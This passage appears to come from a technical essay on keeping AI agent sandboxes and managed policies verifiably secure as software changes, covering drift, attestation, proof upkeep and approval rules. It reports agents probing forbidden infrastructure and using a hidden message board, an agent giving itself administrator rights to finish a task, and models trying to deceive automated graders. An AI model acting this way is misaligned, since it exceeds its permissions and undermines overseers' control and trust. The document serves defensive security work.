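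How much isolation helps depends on the agent's job. If an agent analyses files offline and returns a short report to a person, isolation can prevent most direct harm, and a small hypervisor with few devices is worth using. The remaining risk is that somebody may act on bad advice in the report. An agent that manages a company's servers may need permission to restart them, which is dangerous. The sandbox can keep it away from everything else, but only narrower permissions or a person's approval can stop it from restarting the wrong server.

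## Keeping the evidence valid as the system changes

Every test, audit and proof applies to one version of a system. In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concluded that it is "not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once". It blamed human error, changes made by people who don't realise they affect security, and unrelated changes that combine over days or weeks to create a security gap.

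### What makes old evidence void

Suppose a company blocks network access in a managed settings file on every laptop, and tests confirm that the block works. Months later, another administrator uses Anthropic's admin console to set a default model for everyone. By default, Claude Code uses only the highest-ranked managed source, and the console outranks the file, so the block stops applying even though neither setting was wrong. Anthropic says that Claude Code shows no warning about the sources it skips, although its status command has listed them since version 2.1.242.

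| Change | Example | Evidence it voids |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | Codex doesn't constrain settings that the administrator's requirements omit, so a new feature can arrive already permitted | Audits of enforcement points, probes |
| Changed default | Since version 2.1.223, Claude Code has combined environment variables from all administrator sources instead of using one source's | Tests of merged settings |
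| Updated dependency | A new release of a package service adds a route to the internet | Probes, audits of that service |
| New settings layer | The console in the example above | Tests and proofs that assumed fewer layers |
| Stronger model | An agent finds a flaw that its predecessors missed | Escape trials |

A model can also change without a new release. OpenAI found that during one of the training runs that produced its internal research model, the model increasingly probed infrastructure it was not supposed to touch. Some of that training took place while agents could still use Artifactory as a message board. The model retained what it had learned after the original board was removed, and agents from the same model rebuilt the board in July.

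Evidence about behaviour also depends on the prompt and the harness. In OpenAI's tests after the incident, using the production harness and system prompt could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. Anyone who edits that prompt should repeat the tests. The PocketFlow proof doesn't have this weakness, because it covers every action a model could request.

### Continuous validation

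OpenAI plans to have its own models regularly attack its research environments and check whether critical invariants still hold. It is also adding automated probers, which repeatedly test the controls, and tripwires, decoys that raise an alert when an agent touches them. The first assessments use OpenAI's existing security teams, and it is working towards a continuous, more autonomous version.

Checks before each run catch a gap that exists at launch. Repeated checks can catch one that opens later, but they may miss it if it closes quickly. If a mistaken firewall rule is in force for ten minutes and probes run once an hour, they have a one-in-six chance of detecting it. It is better to run the probes after every recorded change and use the hourly check for changes that nobody recorded.

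People also have to stop the activity when an alert warrants it. OpenAI's staff received an alert on 27 June and let the evaluation continue. Under the new procedure, the teams on call are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

### Rerunning tests and proofs

The simplest protection is to rerun the tests and proofs on every change to the code or the policy, and to block the change if any of them fails. This catches changes that break a known requirement, but it misses changes made outside the repository, such as in the admin console, and changes that break a requirement nobody has written down.

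Proofs can also fail after a code change that doesn't affect the program's behaviour. In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, Mandiga and Li (2026) made 458 such changes to small Lean programs, used Lean to confirm that each new version was equivalent to the original, and reran the original proofs. When a change moved code into a separate function, on average 4.3% of the human-written proofs still passed, compared with 13.3% to 26.8% of proofs from three specialised AI models.

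Most of the broken human proofs were easy to repair. A predefined edit to one identifier fixed 51 of the 54 human proofs that Mandiga and Li tried to repair this way, and 58 of 85 AI proofs. The human proofs covered only 46 simple tasks, so the rates for a harness could be quite different. Still, a team should expect many false alarms and make sure nobody responds by weakening the theorem.

### What it costs to maintain a proof

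seL4's developers recorded how much work various changes caused during the original project:

| Change to seL4 | Design and coding | Repairing the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimisation with the same behaviour | Not reported | Low, roughly in proportion to the change |
| System call that combines existing calls | One day | Less than one person-week |
| Interrupts, Arm page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
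| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | Not reported; under 5% of the code | About one person-year |

The reply permissions took a lot of work to verify because they broke invariants that the whole kernel relied on. The effort therefore depends more on how many invariants a change affects than on how many lines it alters. By 2022, seL4 had more than a million lines of proof (Andronick, *The seL4 Verification Journey*, 2022). *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, quotes a review that called seL4's verification "a powerful disincentive to changing the kernel".

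A team can avoid constantly repairing a proof by verifying one frozen version of the code and updating the proof at the end. *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (2012) reports that the Verisoft XT project at first tracked every change to the production code, which took time away from verification. Verifying a frozen version saves that time, but the proof doesn't cover the product in use until the final update. For an agent harness, I expect it would work better to put the permission check in a small component that rarely changes and let the rest of the harness change freely.

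AI is reducing the work needed to repair proofs. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) describes a model that writes seL4 proofs with a plain-language explanation of each step, so that people can inspect and repair them. In *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs*, Wang (2026) used OpenAI's Codex to repair the proof of a garbage collector, a program that reclaims unused memory. The original proof depended on older objects never pointing to newer ones, but a new feature made that false. The repair took 59.3 hours of Codex activity and 415 human prompts over 12 days, after people had spent well over a year preparing the code and earlier proofs.

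The proof assistant accepted the main theorem on 29 April. Two days later, an audit found that the specification of the C program still contained the old assumption and so excluded the programs that the new feature was for. Rerunning the proof would not have revealed this. Wang's team removed the assumption, which came from the earlier human proof rather than from Codex.

### Signed settings and reproducible builds

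A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different hash. If an administrator signs the hash of a policy file with a secret key, a program can check that the policy it received is the one the administrator signed. The signature doesn't show that the policy is sensible, and an old policy still passes the check unless it has an expiry date.

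Codex keeps a signed copy of its cloud-managed requirements, with an expiry date. According to OpenAI, it fetches a new copy if the old one is corrupted, expired or tied to a different login. If the fetch fails, Codex runs without those requirements, so the agent can end up with no cloud-managed policy even when the signature check detects tampering.

Claude Code still applies an edited local copy until the next successful fetch, but since version 2.1.198 it has waited for the server to confirm certain values in the copy, such as proxy addresses and credentials, before applying them. Otherwise, an edited copy could redirect the request meant to correct it.

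These checks all rely on the program that performs them. Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings* calls these settings "a client-side control, not a security boundary", because a user may be able to run a modified copy of Claude Code or a version too old to fetch the settings. A company therefore needs to verify the program as well as the policy.

A build is reproducible if the same source code always produces exactly the same program. Two people can then build the program separately and compare hashes. If a build server had inserted something into one copy, the hashes would differ. The comparison doesn't detect flaws in the source code or malicious changes made by a compiler that both people used.

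### Remote attestation

A modified program can report any hash it likes, so somebody else has to measure it. In remote attestation, the hardware or the hypervisor measures the program and signs the result. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used this to let users check that an online agent really runs the safety filter its developer advertises:

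1. The platform loads the open-source filter into an enclave, a protected area isolated from the rest of the machine, and computes a hash of the code, m.
2. The filter loads the developer's private agent and passes it the user's message, x. It checks the agent's work and releases a response, r.
3. The filter computes d = Hash(x, r), and the platform signs a statement containing m and d.
4. The user checks the signature, compares m with a hash computed from the public source code, and recomputes d.

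In tests, the user's check caught all 10 changes to the filter's code, all 100 to the signed statement, and all 100 to the response. Generating responses took 25% to 38% longer. The machine cost 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary one, but still only 19 cents an hour.

A valid statement shows that the filter ran, but the filter may still miss unsafe content. One that Jin and colleagues used caught only 54% of it. The measurement also doesn't cover the agent, which loads later. If the agent can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the filter, so a coding agent's shell should run outside the enclave.

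Attestation can go out of date during a task. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a simulated system that compares an agent's model, tools and system prompt with approved versions when a request first arrives. It doesn't check agents that the request reaches later, or measure the container or the host. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes a system that reduces the work of repeated checks by measuring only the components added since the last one. Users send a fresh random number with each request so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting the agent's actions too, by checking whether they fit the job it was authorised to do.

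Attestation depends on the platform's signing key staying secret. In 2025 researchers with physical access to recent Intel servers extracted attestation keys by observing traffic between the processor and its memory. They could then run work outside the protected environment and still pass attestation. This attack is less of a risk for a company that attests machines in its own locked building than for one that relies on someone else's server.

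### Alerts when the effective policy drifts

Drift is an unapproved change in the effective policy. Claude Code can run a hook, such as a script that sends an alert, whenever a settings file changes. But Anthropic says these hooks don't run when server-delivered settings arrive or a device-management policy changes. They would therefore miss the console change that disabled the network denial.

OpenAI advises Codex administrators to compare users' configuration files with the managed policy from time to time. This comparison catches edited files, but it misses an update that makes the harness interpret the same file differently. An engineer can catch both by giving the harness on each machine a fixed list of requests and comparing its decisions with the approved ones. If the list had included a network request, this check would also have caught the console change. It still misses changes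 that affect only requests that aren't on the list.

The check has to cover running sessions, because a session left open for weeks can lag behind the rest of the company, according to Anthropic.

### A second approver

Only an organisation's Owners can edit Claude Code's server-managed settings. The audit log records who made each change, from which device, and the old and new values, which helps the organisation find a bad change afterwards. To prevent bad changes, the organisation can keep its policy in a repository that requires two administrators to approve each change.

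Two people can still approve a mistake if they see only the edited text. In the console example, they would see a line that sets a default model and looks harmless. Showing them how the effective policy changes would be more useful, and a solver can calculate this for the parts it can model. If the new policy permits nothing that the old one refused, one approval may be enough. A change should need two approvals if it adds a permission or alters the tests, the monitoring or the list of approvers.

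Claude Code also asks users to approve some settings that their organisation sends, including hooks and certain sandbox options. If a user refuses, Claude Code exits. This gives users a chance to notice if somebody has taken over an administrator's account. But Anthropic's list of settings that need approval doesn't include rules that allow more actions, and in non-interactive sessions Claude Code applies the settings without asking.

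### Why an agent should not approve its own boundary

Agents now write much of their developers' code, which can include the harness, the sandbox configuration and the tests that check both. An agent can reasonably propose changes to these, but if it can also approve them, it can grant itself any permission and the administrator's policy no longer limits it.

An agent can misuse this power without hostile intentions, simply by loosening the boundary when it blocks a task. In one of OpenAI's training runs, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine and used them to change the time. It received a reward for this, which could encourage similar behaviour later.

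Using a second agent as the approver solves only part of the problem. Two copies of a model are likely to miss the same flaws, and the agent that wrote the work may try to influence the reviewer. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to deceive the automated graders of their work, but found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers.

People can't carefully read everything that agents write, but they don't have to if the files that define the boundary are few and separate from the rest. Wang's team used a similar division of work. Codex could freely write and change lemmas, but new or changed definitions required discussion, and nobody could add an assumption to the program's specification without evidence that the program needed it. Codex proposed the invariant that rescued the proof, and people decided whether it was the right one. Agents can also review boundary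 changes if they can reject them but not approve them, because a mistaken rejection causes delay but doesn't widen the boundary.

### An assurance case for network access

An assurance case is a structured argument that connects a claim to its evidence and states the assumptions in between. Suppose a company runs a coding agent in a sandbox on its own servers. The administrator's layer, M, denies network access, and a denial overrides any grant. The sandbox can reach only the model's API. The company claims that no setting in the user layer, U, can let the agent reach anything except that API.

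A user setting could make the claim false in three ways. It could cause one of the harness's own tools to connect, open the sandbox's network to the agent's programs, or make the API fetch something from the internet. The first three assumptions in the table rule out the first way, the next two rule out the other two, and the last assumption protects the rest from tampering.

| Assumption | Evidence | What would void it |
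|---|---|---|
| U cannot lift M's network denial | Solver proof of the merge rule; tests that compare the code with the formula, including wildcards | A change to the merge code, a new kind of rule or a new settings layer |
| The policy in force contains the denial | A network request to the running harness, which must refuse it | A policy edit or a new managed source |
| Every harness tool that can use the network obeys the policy | Audit that traces each network call back to its callers | A new tool or an updated library |
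| The sandbox ignores U when it sets its network rules | Tests that change each user setting in turn and run a connection probe | A new setting or a changed default |
| The API doesn't fetch web pages for the agent | Requests that try to turn on web search or similar features | A new feature from the model's provider |
| No user or agent can change M, the harness or the sandbox | Audit of write access, signed policy, attestation and escape trials | A new administrator, a leaked key or a stronger model |

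The assumption about the API is easy to overlook. If a user setting turns on the provider's web search, the agent gains internet access through a connection the firewall correctly allows.

If the engineer judges that each assumption has at most a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is no more than 6%, whether or not they are independent. The last row should probably have a higher figure than the others, because part of its evidence comes from trials with today's models. The claim also covers only user settings, so it doesn't rule out an agent reaching the network by exploiting a flaw in the sandbox.

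The company can automate much of the upkeep. Each row stores the hashes of the code and settings that its evidence covers, and the launch program doesn't start the agent if any of them has changed. Some events in the table, such as a new feature in the provider's API or the release of a model that is better at finding flaws, don't change a hash. The rows they affect need an expiry date.

Suppose an update adds a web browser to the harness. The solver's proof remains valid if the merge code is unchanged, but the audit of the tools is out of date. The engineer traces the browser's network calls and finds that it runs outside the sandbox and checks its own list of permitted sites, which users can edit. The claim is now false, and the company has to turn the browser off or make it obey M before restarting the agent.
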